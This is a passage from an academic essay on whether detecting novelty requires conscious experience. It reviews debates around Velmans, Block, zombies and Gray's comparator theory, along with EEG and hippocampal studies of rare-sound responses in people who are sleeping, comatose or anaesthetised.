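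Lackner and Garrett's experiment came closer to what he needed. They played an ambiguous sentence to the attended ear, such as "Visiting relatives can be a bore", and asked listeners to paraphrase it at once. The other ear received a sentence 5 to 10 decibels quieter that favoured one reading. In this example, it was a complaint about relatives who visit often, which favoured the reading that relatives who visit can be boring. Listeners could report nothing systematic about the quieter sentence, but they tended to give the paraphrase it favoured. A single word would not have produced this effect, because the listener needed at least the phrase "relatives who visit".

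Holender agreed that the analysis was complex, and took this as a reason to think that attention had switched and the analysis was conscious. Velmans replied that people who had consciously understood the quieter sentence and combined it with the other one should have been able to report something about it afterwards. This reply is fair, but a listener busy composing a paraphrase might quickly forget a sentence she had only half attended to.

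Even on the most favourable reading, the experiment involves only one level of novelty, an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. The listeners already knew the words and the grammar. The experiment therefore counts against Bjork's claim that nothing happens without the conscious processor, but not against the claim that people need conscious analysis for something wholly unfamiliar, such as a word in an unknown language. No one tested whether the listeners' brains registered the quieter sentence as new, so the listeners might have understood it without detecting any novelty.

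An experiment by Marcel suggests that people cannot use context to select a word's meaning when they are unaware of the word. He showed three words in a row, such as "save", "bank" and "river". When "bank" followed "save" and was clearly visible for 500 milliseconds, it sped up responses to "money" but not to "river". When he showed "bank" for 10 milliseconds and masked it so that people could detect it no better than chance, it activated both meanings and sped up responses to both words. Velmans attributes the difference to focal attention, which a mask disrupts along with awareness. He may be right, but because the mask disrupts both, the experiment cannot show that selecting a meaning doesn't require experience. Later experimenters have tested more directly whether people can combine words they are unaware of.

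### Whether awareness comes too late

Velmans has another argument, which applies even to attended speech. Grosjean played longer and longer fragments of spoken words and found that people needed an average of 333 milliseconds to identify a word in isolation, but 199 milliseconds in a normal sentence. The first 200 milliseconds of a word contain about two phonemes. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a typical pair of opening phonemes leaves 87 candidates, so listeners must be using the sentence to choose among them.

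Velmans cites evidence that awareness of a stimulus takes at least 200 milliseconds to arise after the signal reaches the cortex. He concludes that listeners have already used the context to identify a word by the time they become aware of it. He also gives the example of a sentence that uses "permit" first as a verb and then as a noun. Readers silently stress the right syllable each time, so they must have worked out the grammar before the word sounded in their heads.

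The gap between identification and awareness is smaller than he suggests. The figure of 200 milliseconds comes partly from Libet's disputed experiments on touch. White's *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness* puts the conscious perception of colour at about 150 to 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. If hearing is similar, awareness and identification might occur at about the same time.

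The argument also works best for things that people identify at once. The woman may lie awake for several minutes, hear the scrape again, wonder whether it is a bin and listen for wheels. Her awareness of the first scrape comes long before she identifies it, so it is early enough to contribute. Mandler thought that conscious states contribute in such cases by marking the points in a search where the next step isn't obvious and by giving extra activation to the information the person needs. Velmans replies that information enters consciousness only if focal attention has already selected it, so the extra activation would be redundant.

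He accepts that people may need focal attention to identify unfamiliar stimuli and learn new patterns, and that experience nearly always accompanies this attention. But he claims that experience results from focal attention and does none of the processing. He distinguishes three meanings of "conscious process": a person is conscious of the process, she is conscious of its results, or consciousness affects how the process runs. He accepts that some processes are conscious in the first two senses but thinks none are in the third.

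A test of this would ideally involve focal attention without experience. Velmans admits that the two are hard to separate completely, because whatever removes experience usually disrupts focal attention too. His best case comes from experiments by Nissen and Bullemer, in which a light appeared in one of four places and participants pressed the matching key. For some participants, the lights repeated a fixed sequence of ten. After 80 repetitions, their reaction times had fallen by half, and they could describe the sequence. Other participants, who had to count tones at the same time, learned nothing, so the learning apparently required focal attention.

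Patients with severe amnesia also got faster over four blocks of the sequence, and slowed sharply when the fifth block was random. None of them reported noticing a sequence, and none remarked that it had gone, whereas five of the eight healthy participants did so unprompted. The slowing shows that the patients had learned the sequence and that this no longer helped them. But they would have slowed in the same way if they had lost the benefit of a correct prediction without registering any change, so the result doesn't establish that they detected novelty. They presumably also experienced each light, so at most the study shows that people can learn a pattern without being aware of it.

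### Replies from Block and other commentators

Block objects to the article's central inference in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, one of dozens of commentaries the journal printed. Even if people can do each task without experience, it does not follow that experience does nothing when they have it. Similarly, people can get rich without a business degree, but some do get rich by means of one. Block's objection defeats the inference from "not required" to "has no effect". It does not challenge the claim that novelty can be detected without experience, because he accepts for the sake of argument that experience may not be required for any of the processing reviewed.

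Block also thinks the evidence favours an active role for experience. In Schacter's model, information reaches the executive system only through experience. If experience were just an output, some information should occasionally reach the executive system without it. Block finds no convincing example of this in the survey. He says the amnesic patients are a poor example because they might have been briefly aware of the sequence and then forgotten it. Velmans had partly anticipated this objection by citing similar learning in healthy young adults.

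Block also gives the example of a patient who could not recognise faces. She looked at pictures of eight actors she knew well and could not identify any of them. When the experimenters told her that all eight had the same occupation, she worked out what it was and then recognised them more or less normally, apparently with the usual feeling of familiarity. So the information seems to have reached her reasoning and her experience together.

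If brains work as Schacter's model describes, people need experience to identify any unfamiliar stimulus that requires reasoning. However, there is little evidence for the model. If focal attention always produces experience, as Velmans nearly says, experience would accompany it even if experience had no effects. Block calls it foolish to think the evidence gives much support to any theory.

In another commentary printed with Block's, Kenneth Bowers described a task in which people saw up to 15 clue words, one after another, and had to find a single word related to them all. Their guesses often moved closer to the solution before they realised it. Once they had a hunch, they began testing it against the clues. The number of clues they needed to get a hunch did not correlate with the number they needed to test it, so Bowers inferred that getting a hunch and testing it are different processes.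 He found it improbable that anyone could test a hypothesis without being conscious of it.

The task resembles what the woman does when she thinks of a bin and checks the idea against the whistle. Bowers is probably right that testing a hunch differs from having one. But if someone can test a hunch, she can use it in reasoning, which makes it access-conscious. Bowers gives no separate reason to think she must also experience it.

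Richard Carlson complained that the article never explains in theoretical terms what consciousness is. He imagined a theory on which every step of thought is conscious. It would contain laws about how one conscious state leads to another, but nobody would expect to be conscious of the laws. So even if people cannot introspect how they identified a word, their experiences may still have played a part in identifying it. This is a serious problem for the argument from introspection, including the example of the word "permit", but not for the evidence about timing.

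Velmans (1996), in *Consciousness and the "Causal Paradox"*, accepts that consciousness appears necessary for complex and novel activity from a first-person perspective. In his 1991 article, he had already denied that experience is causally ineffective from that perspective. He holds that an account of what a person feels and an account of what her brain does describe the same events from different viewpoints, and that experience appears only in the first account. His position is milder than the claim that experience does nothing, but it is also harder to say what evidence would count against it.

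### A recent defence

White, writing in January 2026, defends a similar position. He argues that information in the brain can be conscious but the processes operating on it cannot. He traces the idea back to George Miller in 1962 and finds versions of it in papers from 2021 and 2023. White thinks researchers who credit consciousness with some function usually confuse information with the fact that it is conscious. Bernard Baars, for example, wrote that becoming conscious of an event seems to help people store a memory of it. White replies that what matters is where the information is in the brain and which processes can reach it there.

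He makes the same complaint about Block's example of hearing a sound on the left or right. The two sounds differ in information, and both may be equally conscious. If he is right, the woman's brain can place the scrape outside the window because it has information about where the sound came from, and it would have that information even if none of it were conscious.

White goes further and says that a system exactly like a human brain, but with no conscious information in it, would work in exactly the same way. He infers this from treating the brain as an information processor and assuming that being conscious is something over and above the processing, not from observing such a system. He allows that experience may have some function of its own. But he says that nobody has yet proposed a mechanism that generates experience, and without one it is difficult to say what removing it would change.

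### Zombies and conscious inessentialism

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just as people do but has no experience. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, use zombies to defend what Flanagan had earlier named conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity people do with conscious experience could in principle be done without it. This is stronger than the claim that most behaviour doesn't need consciousness, and it applies to identifying a strange noise as well as to playing chess.

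Todd Moody argued in 1994 that the view needs qualification. He imagined a planet much like Earth whose inhabitants are zombies, beings with no conscious experience. A zombie who grew up among people could learn to talk about dreams and pain, but Moody thought a whole planet of zombies would never invent the words. Visitors from Earth could therefore tell that the inhabitants were zombies.

Flanagan and Polger reply that conscious inessentialism implies nothing about whether anyone could recognise a zombie. They also describe how zombies might come to use words such as "seeing" and "dreams". Zombies notice that other zombies sometimes walk into trees, so they start to shout warnings, and they come to use "seeing" for having one's light receptors pointed the right way. At night their speech centres stay active while they recharge, and in the morning they report what ran through those centres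 and call the reports "dreams". Flanagan and Polger admit that the story is far-fetched, but their argument only requires it to be possible.

Moody concedes that zombies could behave in complex ways very like ours, and that their mathematics and natural science would probably be similar too. To do science, zombies would have to notice unexpected results and trace them to their causes. So even if Moody's argument succeeds, it shows that zombies would lack certain concepts of experience, not that they couldn't detect or identify anything new.

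A more relevant suggestion is that, although evolution can build in responses to standard dangers, a creature may have to feel pain or pleasure to learn about the particular dangers and opportunities of the place where it lives. Flanagan and Polger answer that computers learn without awareness and that people often do too. If computers have no experience, as most people would grant for those of 1995, the example shows that some learning doesn't require experience, but not that people could do every kind of learning without it.

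Flanagan and Polger maintain that zombies are possible both in logic and under the laws of nature. Their only support for the second claim is that no known law rules zombies out, which is weak evidence without an accepted theory of experience. But they suspect that consciousness does help humans learn, and they warn that it could be essential to our kind of intelligent life even if another kind could do without it.

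### If the processing is the experience

Some philosophers reject thought experiments that take experience away and leave everything else in place. Flanagan and Polger mention one version of this objection in a note: if mental states are brain states, two brains in exactly the same state cannot differ in whether they are conscious. Functionalists identify experience with what a system does instead of what it is made of, so they would say that a machine carrying out all the relevant processing would thereby have experience. On either view, White's unconscious duplicate of a brain is impossible, just as one cannot remove the motion of a gas's molecules and leave its heat.

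Velmans's evidence mostly separates experience from early processing, and he found that experience and focal attention nearly always occur together. He thought the separation refuted functionalism, but a functionalist can identify experience with focal attention, or with the part of it that makes information available throughout the brain, and accept that people identify familiar words before experience begins.

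Under the identity reply, whether novelty detection needs experience depends on which processing is identified with experience. An adaptive resonance program rejects a poor match by doing one division and comparing the result with a threshold, and few functionalists would regard that as enough for experience. They might well regard the woman's efforts as enough, since she keeps the sound in mind, compares it with several possibilities and uses what she knows about the street. If so, she could not identify the scrape the way she does without experience, but a program that reached the same answer by a much simpler route might have none. Someone who identifies experience with a particular kind of brain state could go further and deny experience to a machine that went through the same steps as she did.

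## Novelty responses in sleep, coma, anaesthesia and to unnoticed stimuli

People might need experience to detect novelty even if machines do not. Researchers test this by playing unexpected sounds to people who are asleep, comatose or anaesthetised, or who are awake but notice nothing unusual. If a person's brain responds differently to the unexpected sounds, it has registered some difference, regardless of what the person experienced. Most of these experiments use sound because, as *Automatic Sensory Predictions* notes, it can reach the brain when the eyes are closed or attention is elsewhere.

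### The oddball method

In an oddball experiment, a person hears one sound repeatedly and a different sound occasionally, while electrodes on her scalp pick up small changes in voltage. Other brain activity obscures the response to any single sound, so experimenters average the recordings over many repetitions and compare the averages for the rare and common sounds.

An attentive listener usually shows three responses to the rare sound. The mismatch negativity is a dip in voltage at about 120 milliseconds. A positive wave called the P3a follows and ends by about 250 milliseconds, and a later positive wave, the P3b, lasts from about 300 to 700 milliseconds (Naccache, King and colleagues, 2015, *Neural detection of complex sound sequences or of statistical regularities*). Psychologists usually interpret the mismatch negativity as the output of a comparator, the P3a as a sign that the sound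 has drawn attention, and the P3b as a sign that the listener is updating her working memory. Naccache and colleagues think that the first two responses can occur unconsciously, but that a P3b to a broken rule requires consciousness.

A rare tone can evoke a bigger response simply because cells that respond to the common tone have adapted to it, while cells that prefer the rare tone have not. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* distinguishes this adaptation from true deviance detection, in which cells respond because the tone broke a regularity. Adaptation already occurs in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and it can occur without feedback. Deviance detection seems to begin in the cortex and probably depends on feedback.

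Adaptation still counts as the lowest grade of novelty detection, since Sokolov's novelty cell works in much the same way. But adaptation cannot explain a response to a familiar tone in the wrong place.

### Rare sounds in sleeping and waking listeners

The brain still detects rare sounds in many conditions. *Neurons along the auditory pathway exhibit a hierarchical organization of prediction error* reports recordings from single neurons at several points between the ear and the higher auditory cortex. It divides each neuron's extra response to a rare tone into a part due to repetition of the common tone and a part due to a failed prediction. The part due to failed prediction grew from the midbrain to the thalamus and again to the cortex, and this pattern was consistent across species and states of awareness.

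In 2015, Strauss and colleagues reported that an early response to a rare change of sound, at about 85 milliseconds, similarly persisted in deep human sleep. But this response did not appear when the final sound in a sequence matched the ones just before it and was unexpected only because of the pattern in the rest of the block. According to Naccache and colleagues, the later response to such broken patterns also disappears in sleep, so sleepers' brains apparently do not register them.

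One possible reason is that signals do not travel as far in a sleeping brain. *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep* reports that sleep weakens responses to speech more at each stage from the auditory cortex to the language areas, and that the brain responds less selectively to meaningful sounds. It also cites experiments in which the effects of a magnetic pulse applied to the brain spread much less widely during NREM sleep. A comparison made within the auditory cortex could survive this breakdown better than one that depends on several regions. If so, the breakdown might cause both the loss of comparisons across regions and the loss of experience.

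By contrast, an experiment on awake listeners suggests that a brain may have to be aware of a regularity to detect a violation of it. Listeners had to pick out a regular stream of tones from a cloud of other tones, and sometimes failed to hear the stream. *Does the mismatch negativity operate on a consciously accessible memory trace?* reports that an early response to deviant tones, at about 55 milliseconds, disappeared when listeners did not perceive the regular stream.

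That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the sleep results, since the sleepers were presumably not aware of the regularity either. To explain the difference, the study suggests that the common and rare tones may have activated overlapping groups of neurons when people failed to hear them, and that the sounds and their timing differed from those in the sleep experiment. It accepts that other sounds might produce the response without perception. More generally, a cloud of tones that keeps a stream out of awareness may also stop the brain from grouping the stream's tones together, which would leave it no regularity to compare the deviant with.

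Distraction can also keep people from noticing a stimulus. Marti, Thibault and Dehaene (2014), in *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, gave people a demanding visual task either while they were first hearing a regularity or later, when it was violated. The earliest responses to violations of short-range regularities, at 100 to 130 milliseconds, were the same with or without the task, and they depended mainly on how likely one tone was to follow another. Detecting these violations therefore didn't require attention. But a distracted person may still hear the tones, as Block thinks the woman in conversation heard the drill, so the result is little evidence about whether detection requires experience.

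A more precise method is to let people hear a tone without noticing that it is new. *Neural responses to sensory novelty with and without conscious access*, a 2020 preprint, describes an experiment in which researchers first measured the smallest difference between tones that each participant could detect. Participants then heard sequences whose last tone was the same as the others, different by less than that threshold, or clearly different, and said whether it had changed. The experiment therefore tested whether they were aware of the change, not just of the tone.

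The P3 response (the family of waves that includes the P3a and P3b) and reaction times best predicted whether participants would notice the change. Pupil size did not, although pupils widened when the sounds were unexpectedly uncertain. These results do not establish that the brain needs awareness to process novelty fully. Participants had to make a decision on every trial, and the preprint links the P3 to evaluating the stimulus and deciding. A difference below threshold is also a weak signal, so a missing response may just mean that the brain received little information about the difference.

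*Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* gives another reason not to treat late brain responses as a marker of experience. The study used speech reduced to a few whistling tones, which people may hear as either noise or speech, and did not ask them to report what they heard. The P3b, a late response, grew only for sounds that people both heard as speech and needed for their task. The study concludes that negative waves of middle latency are more likely correlates of conscious perception. If that is right, a person could experience a strange sound without showing a P3b.

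### The local–global test

These results provide little evidence about responses to broken patterns. *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities* (Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test that separates these responses from responses to rare tones. Each trial is a group of five tones, either AAAAA or AAAAB, and the test uses two kinds of block.

| Common group | Rare group | What is unexpected about the rare group |
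|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAB | The last tone changes, and the whole group is rare |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | Only the whole group is rare, because the usual change is missing |

*Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* describes two ways to compare the responses. The local effect is the difference in response between groups of tones that end in a change and groups that do not. The global effect is the difference in response between rare and common groups. Each group is rare in one kind of block and common in the other, so the global comparison has the same tones on both sides. Any difference must therefore come from what the brain has stored about the rest of the block.

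In healthy people, a change of tone produced an early response in the auditory cortex whether or not they were paying attention. The response to a rare group of tones came later and spread across much of the brain, and it appeared only in people who were paying attention and noticed the rare groups. Bekinschtein and colleagues also tested eight patients who could not communicate, and only the conscious ones showed this later response. The researchers proposed it as a signature of conscious processing that doctors could look for at the bedside.

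To notice that a change is missing, a listener has to keep the usual pattern in mind for several seconds. According to some models, including the global neuronal workspace theory, keeping information active for that long requires consciousness, which is why the global effect was expected to require it too. But that claim about memory was an assumption behind the test, and people who doubt it can agree that the global effect needs a lasting memory while denying that the memory needs experience.

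The effect can also be missing in conscious people who haven't noticed the rule. They may still hear every tone, so the effect cannot track experience in general. It seems to track noticing the rule, and a person who has noticed a rule can usually report it and count its violations, which makes the information access-conscious in Block's sense. The correlation also doesn't show whether the brain needs awareness to detect the missing change, or detects it first and becomes aware of it as a result.

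Pupil responses give a similar result, although they did not predict noticing in the 2020 experiment. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* reports that healthy volunteers' pupils widened more for rare groups than for common ones, but not for a simple change of tone. Among volunteers who listened without instructions, this difference between rare and common groups appeared only in those who discovered the rule. Perhaps a slight change in pitch and a broken rule affect the pupil through different routes.

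Mice also show some sensitivity to the broken pattern. *Parallel mechanisms signal a hierarchy of sequence structure violations* found that certain inhibitory neurons in the mouse auditory cortex responded slightly more to AAAAA when the animal had come to expect AAAAB. The difference was weak, but it was enough to tell rare groups from common ones better than chance. Anaesthesia affected it, and the researchers did not find it when B was the repeated tone. They suspect that higher areas store the pattern and send only faint signals back to the auditory cortex.

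### Patients who are awake but unresponsive

Doctors describe a patient as vegetative if she is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. *Residual Language Abilities Correlate With Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes a minimally conscious patient as one who shows inconsistent but reproducible behaviour that is more than a reflex. The group that developed the local–global test later recorded from 49 patients who could not communicate, and again reported that only conscious patients showed the global effect. In another study, the group tested 31 vegetative patients.

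According to Naccache and colleagues, the only two vegetative patients to show a late global effect developed signs of minimal consciousness within three or four days. They suggest that the electrodes had detected consciousness before doctors could. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any apparent counterexample can be explained as a missed diagnosis. Patients whose brains can still detect a broken pattern may also have less damage and so be closer to recovery, even if they experienced nothing during the test.

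### The global effect in coma

Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (2015), in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness*, looked for the global effect in patients who were much less likely to be conscious. All 24 were in a coma after cardiac arrest had deprived their brains of oxygen. Doctors sedated them and cooled them to 33°C for a day. The researchers recorded each patient during this treatment and again after rewarming, within two days of the start of the coma. The sounds lasted either 100 or 150 milliseconds, and the "different" sound differed in length, not pitch.

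They trained a program to distinguish the responses to rare and common groups, rather than looking for a particular wave, and tested it on trials not used in training. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.6 means that, given one rare and one common trial chosen at random, the program ranks them correctly 60 per cent of the time.

| People tested | Number with a global effect | Average score |
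|---|---|---|
| Comatose, cooled and sedated | 5 of 24 | 0.59 |
| Comatose, after rewarming | 7 of 24 | 0.60 |
| Awake and listening actively | 4 of 11 | 0.72 |
| Awake and listening passively | 2 of 10 | 0.56 |

Two patients showed the effect both times, so ten showed it at least once. The patients' scores are averages for those ten. All five who showed it while cooled had the lowest score on an arousal scale, meaning that nothing could rouse them. Tzovara and colleagues concluded that a brain can detect a violation of a complex sequence without consciousness.

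Surprisingly, the comatose patients did better than the passive listeners, and the program found the supposedly simpler local effect in only four patients. Tzovara and colleagues attribute the second result to the design of the blocks. In half of them, the listener should expect a change at the end of the group, so the local comparison mixes surprising changes with unsurprising ones.

Naccache and colleagues objected that the patients might have detected something simpler than a broken pattern. Tone B is much rarer in blocks where AAAAB is rare than in blocks where AAAAB is common. A brain that tracks only how often each tone occurs will therefore produce a larger mismatch negativity to B when AAAAB is rare. A program could use this difference to separate rare groups of tones from common ones, even if the brain had stored nothing about groups.

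Naccache and colleagues had evidence that this can happen. In earlier work on healthy people and on 165 recordings from vegetative or minimally conscious patients, their team found that a program could decode the global effect in two separate periods. In the late period, a program trained on one type of group, such as AAAAB, still worked on the other, so the signal probably reflected the broken rule. Before 250 milliseconds, the program did considerably worse when the type of group changed. Naccache and colleagues said that most of the results from the comatose patients came from this early period.

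Naccache and colleagues also thought the patients might have been conscious. Doctors often give a muscle relaxant during cooling, and a paralysed patient cannot show that she is awake. But some of the patients with a positive result had brain activity so abnormal that Naccache and colleagues would not have expected a late response. They were also suspicious that only 6 of the 21 healthy people showed an effect that every attentive listener in their own studies had shown.

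In their *Reply*, Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues said that the 250-millisecond figure came from a different analysis, which checked only whether the brain responded to the sounds. The healthy listeners with a global effect all had differences after 300 milliseconds. Their controls were also more than twice as old as the young people in earlier studies, and a change in length is harder to hear than a change in pitch. Even the active listeners detected 55 to 92 per cent of the changes. As for paralysis, doctors gave the relaxant only at intervals, to stop severe shivering, and never after rewarming.

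The answer about paralysis is fairly convincing, because seven of the twelve positive recordings came from rewarmed patients. The answer about timing is weaker, because Tzovara and colleagues showed the late differences in four awake people. For the patients, they argued only that results from a different condition are not readily comparable.

They also pointed out that the patients' effect persisted in blocks where the rare group did not end in a change. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the program was detecting a bigger response to any change of tone in the rare groups. But in those blocks the common group does end in a change, so a program trained on them alone could separate the groups by the last tone, without using the pattern. The transfer test that Naccache's team had used would be a better check. Naccache and colleagues say they asked for the data and Tzovara's team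 declined to share them. Tzovara's team proposed that both teams try their versions of the test on the same patients.

The patients' later progress is also inconclusive. Among the first twelve patients, everyone whose score improved between the two recordings woke up, and across all 24, improvement predicted waking with 78 per cent accuracy. Tzovara and colleagues suggest that the ability fades in deteriorating patients, which would explain why studies of patients weeks or months after their injury seldom find it. Naccache and colleagues reply that doctors already use the ordinary mismatch negativity to predict recovery from coma, so the improvement could be in that response.

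Researchers are still trying to settle the dispute. *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, a plan published before the data, describes the question as controversial and proposes to test 30 comatose patients during the first day, using 63 electrodes instead of 19, and to compare the response with a graded score of each patient's condition. The dispute is only about broken patterns. If Naccache and colleagues are right, the comatose brains still registered, without consciousness, that a sound was rarer in one block than in another.

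### Recordings from the hippocampus under anaesthesia

Scalp electrodes average over millions of cells and pick up activity deep in the brain poorly. Sokolov and Gray both placed the comparator in the hippocampus, which surgeons sometimes expose during epilepsy operations. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, used such operations to record from the hippocampus with a fine probe while patients were under general anaesthesia. Three patients heard a series of tones in which one in five was higher or lower than the rest.

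The probe recorded 172 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells that it could not separate. About 71 per cent responded to the tones. For two of the patients, the researchers swapped the common and rare tones halfway through, so that a preference for one pitch would not be mistaken for a response to rarity. In these patients, 37 of 150 units (about 25 per cent) responded differently to rare and common tones, mostly within 300 milliseconds.

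The signal was weak on any single trial. A program that used the recordings to classify tones as rare or not was right 52 to 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. For the patient with fewer units, classification based on the units' activity was no better than chance. The program identified the pitch of the tone more reliably, 60 to 76 per cent of the time.

Responses to rare tones grew over the ten minutes of the experiment. The program became better at detecting rarity but, at least at first, worse at identifying pitch. Katlowitz and colleagues take this as evidence of learning, since adaptation to a repeated tone would not normally build up so slowly. If the anaesthetic had just been wearing off, one might expect the cells to carry more information about both pitch and rarity, so the opposite changes favour learning, although two patients is a very small sample.

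The researchers also trained an artificial neural network to tell two tones apart. They did not train it to detect rare tones, but its activity came to distinguish them from common ones, and the difference grew in a similar way to the one in humans. This suggests that a local circuit could produce the human result on its own, but it does not show that the hippocampus works this way.

The responses described so far involve only the simplest kind of novelty, but the results on language might involve something more demanding. The researchers played 10 to 20 minutes of a podcast to two patients, one of whom had also heard the tones. Nearly all of the 195 units responded differently to different kinds of word, such as nouns and other words. The researchers could partly predict the responses to some words from the responses to others with related meanings, which makes it less likely that the cells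 were reacting only to sound. A program classified individual words by category of meaning with about 60 per cent accuracy, where chance was again 50 per cent.

Katlowitz and colleagues used a language model to calculate how unlikely each word was given the words before it. Firing rates rose slightly with this figure in 187 of the 195 units, with an average correlation of 0.11. This is the finding closest to detecting an unfamiliar combination, because an unlikely word is often a familiar word in an unfamiliar context, like a bark from a treetop. However, unlikely words also tend to be uncommon, and firing rates correlated much more strongly with how common a word was. Showing that the cells registered the combination would require sentences that differ only in how their words combine.

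The researchers also found that the cells' activity carried information about the meaning of the next word, and concluded that the hippocampus was predicting it. This is possible, but neighbouring words in a story are related, so a cell that responds to "dog" will carry some information about a following "barked" even if it predicts nothing.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Baylor College of Medicine warns in *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* that the results come from one type of anaesthesia and one brain region, and may not apply to sleep or coma. The type of drug may well matter. In *Septal and Hippocampal Neurons Contribute to Auditory Relay and Fear Conditioning*, cells in one part of the mouse hippocampus stopped responding to noise within a minute of a pentobarbital injection and recovered over the next 50 minutes.

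### Whether unresponsive people had unreported experiences

These findings count against a need for experience only if the people did not experience the sounds. None of the surgical patients reported any memory of the operation, either in the recovery unit or the next day. But a person may experience something and forget it, especially under drugs that disrupt memory. Katlowitz and colleagues conclude that anaesthesia does not completely block the processing of sounds but does stop the results from becoming explicit memories. If so, the patients' lack of memory is poor evidence that they did not experience the sounds.

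The comatose patients provide stronger evidence. They were sedated, many of the recordings took place while they were cold, and painful stimulation did not rouse them, so probably few of them were awake. Some unresponsive patients in the six-centre study of brain injuries showed signs of following commands, but they were in a different condition. Sleepers are harder to classify because they have experiences when they dream, though not necessarily of the tone that the experimenter is playing.

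Brains detect rare sounds in deep sleep and in coma, and simple adaptation to a repeated sound starts before the signal reaches the cortex. Anyone who thinks all these responses require experience must suppose that people in these conditions briefly experience each rare sound, and perhaps that there is experience in the thalamus, with no evidence except the responses themselves. The claim that human brains need experience to detect rare stimuli therefore looks weak.

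The claim that detecting novelty requires experience is easier to defend for broken patterns. Sleepers seem not to detect them, and distracted people and most vegetative patients lack the late response. The main counterexample is a group of ten comatose patients who seemed to detect broken patterns, though their responses may have reflected only counting. But the sleepers, distracted people and vegetative patients had lost more than awareness. They had also lost other things, such as attention or the long-range connections between brain regions, and any of these losses could prevent the brain from storing the pattern.

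Lamme's recurrent processing theory makes even the results for rare sounds harder to interpret. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation* suggests that true deviance detection depends on feedback between cortical areas. If so, Lamme's theory implies that a sleeper whose cortex detects a deviant sound may experience it, and adaptation would be the only novelty response in these studies that clearly occurs without experience.

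## Gray's argument that errors are detected in a conscious model of the world

The brains of sleeping and comatose people respond to rare sounds, so people probably don't need experience to register a simple mismatch. Experience might still be useful a moment later, when someone has to work out what went wrong. The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray defended a theory of this kind, first in a 1995 article, *The Contents of Consciousness*, and then in his 2004 book, *Consciousness*. In his earlier work on anxiety, he had proposed a mechanism that compares what an animal perceives with what it expected, and he built the theory on it.

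### The comparator loop

Suppose the woman who heard the scrape goes downstairs in the dark to investigate, and expects one more stair than there is. Her brain controls her steps with what Gray called servomechanisms, feedback systems that, like a thermostat, measure the gap between the actual state and the intended one and act to close it. These systems work within tens of milliseconds and without experience, as Dempsey explains in *Consciousness*, a review of Gray's book.

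Meanwhile, her brain predicts what she will perceive next. The prediction depends on what she perceives now, the next step in her planned movement and her memory of what usually follows. Gray attributed this prediction to the septo-hippocampal system, made up of the hippocampus and the neighbouring septum. According to Closer to Truth's *Gray’s Brain-Built World-Model*, an overview of the theory, the septum regulates a rhythm in the hippocampus called theta. Blackmore (2005) writes in *Last great mystery is in the grey cells* that each round of planning, predicting and comparing takes about a tenth of a second.

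Gray placed the comparison in the subiculum, an area that carries much of the hippocampus's output. If what the woman perceives matches the prediction, she keeps walking. When her foot meets the floor too soon, the system interrupts her movement and directs her attention to the mismatch.

Only some of the comparator's results enter experience. Dempsey quotes Gray as saying that those that do are either "unexpected" or "provide salient feedback for ongoing motor programs". So the woman feels the jolt, but not the many small corrections that kept her balanced on the way down.

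Velmans (1995) points out in *The Limits of Neurophysiological Models of Consciousness* that most researchers compare conscious and unconscious processing in healthy adults. Gray's evidence for the link with experience came instead from rats and people with schizophrenia. A rat that has often heard a sound with no consequences is slow to learn that the sound now predicts a shock, an effect called latent inhibition. Gray's group found that this effect was missing in people with acute schizophrenia, some of whom say that familiar things keep catching their attention as if they were new. He suggested that their brains were failing to use memories of past regularities in the comparison. If he was right, the comparator influences what people experience, but it doesn't follow that comparing requires experience.

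### Why Gray thought experience was useful

Gray's argument starts from the delay in conscious perception. Closer to Truth reports that a conscious visual percept takes about a quarter of a second to form after light reaches the eye. A tennis player cannot wait that long to start returning a fast serve, so her brain must start the stroke unconsciously. In *Consciousness*, another review of the book, Bacrac reports that a good player has judged the ball's direction and activated the right muscles even before the ball leaves the server's racket.

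The tennis case shows less than it seems to, because the delay in awareness rules out conscious guidance only by the last part of the ball's flight. A ball travelling at 200 kilometres an hour would cover the 23.77 metres of the court in 0.43 seconds, and a real serve takes longer because the ball slows down. The player could therefore become aware of the ball while it was still in the air, though too late to plan her swing around it. If she judged its direction before the server hit it, she must have relied on the server's movements, which she may have seen consciously and in good time.

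Gray also changed his mind about how long the delay is. In 1995 he suggested that a stimulus takes around 50 milliseconds to become conscious. Velmans objected that roughly the first 200 milliseconds of processing are preconscious, and Gray's later figure, in his book, is much closer to this. The longer delay fits his argument better, because an experience that arose only 50 milliseconds after the stimulus would be early enough to guide many actions.

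Someone who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before she feels the pain, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. Gray argued that the pain makes her less likely to touch the pan again. He thought that experience in general works as a "late error detector", giving the brain "a second look" at something that has just gone wrong, one or two hundred milliseconds after the body could first have responded.

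The second look needs a stable model of the world that combines the senses, because a fast system that handles one narrow task may lack the information needed to explain its failure. The system that controls the woman's foot has no record of how many stairs she believed there were. If her brain combines the feel of the floor, the faint light on the landing and her memory of the staircase, it can find and adjust the wrong expectation. According to Gray, conscious experience is that combined model, which he thought of as a display. He also thought that consciousness smooths out the jerky signals from the eyes, which would otherwise change too fast to be very useful.

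On Gray's account, her brain unconsciously makes the comparison that stops her on the stairs. Experience plays a role only afterwards, when her brain uses the display to check what happened. Gray therefore agrees with people who say that a brain can register novelty unconsciously, but he disagrees with them about what happens next.

### What Gray conceded

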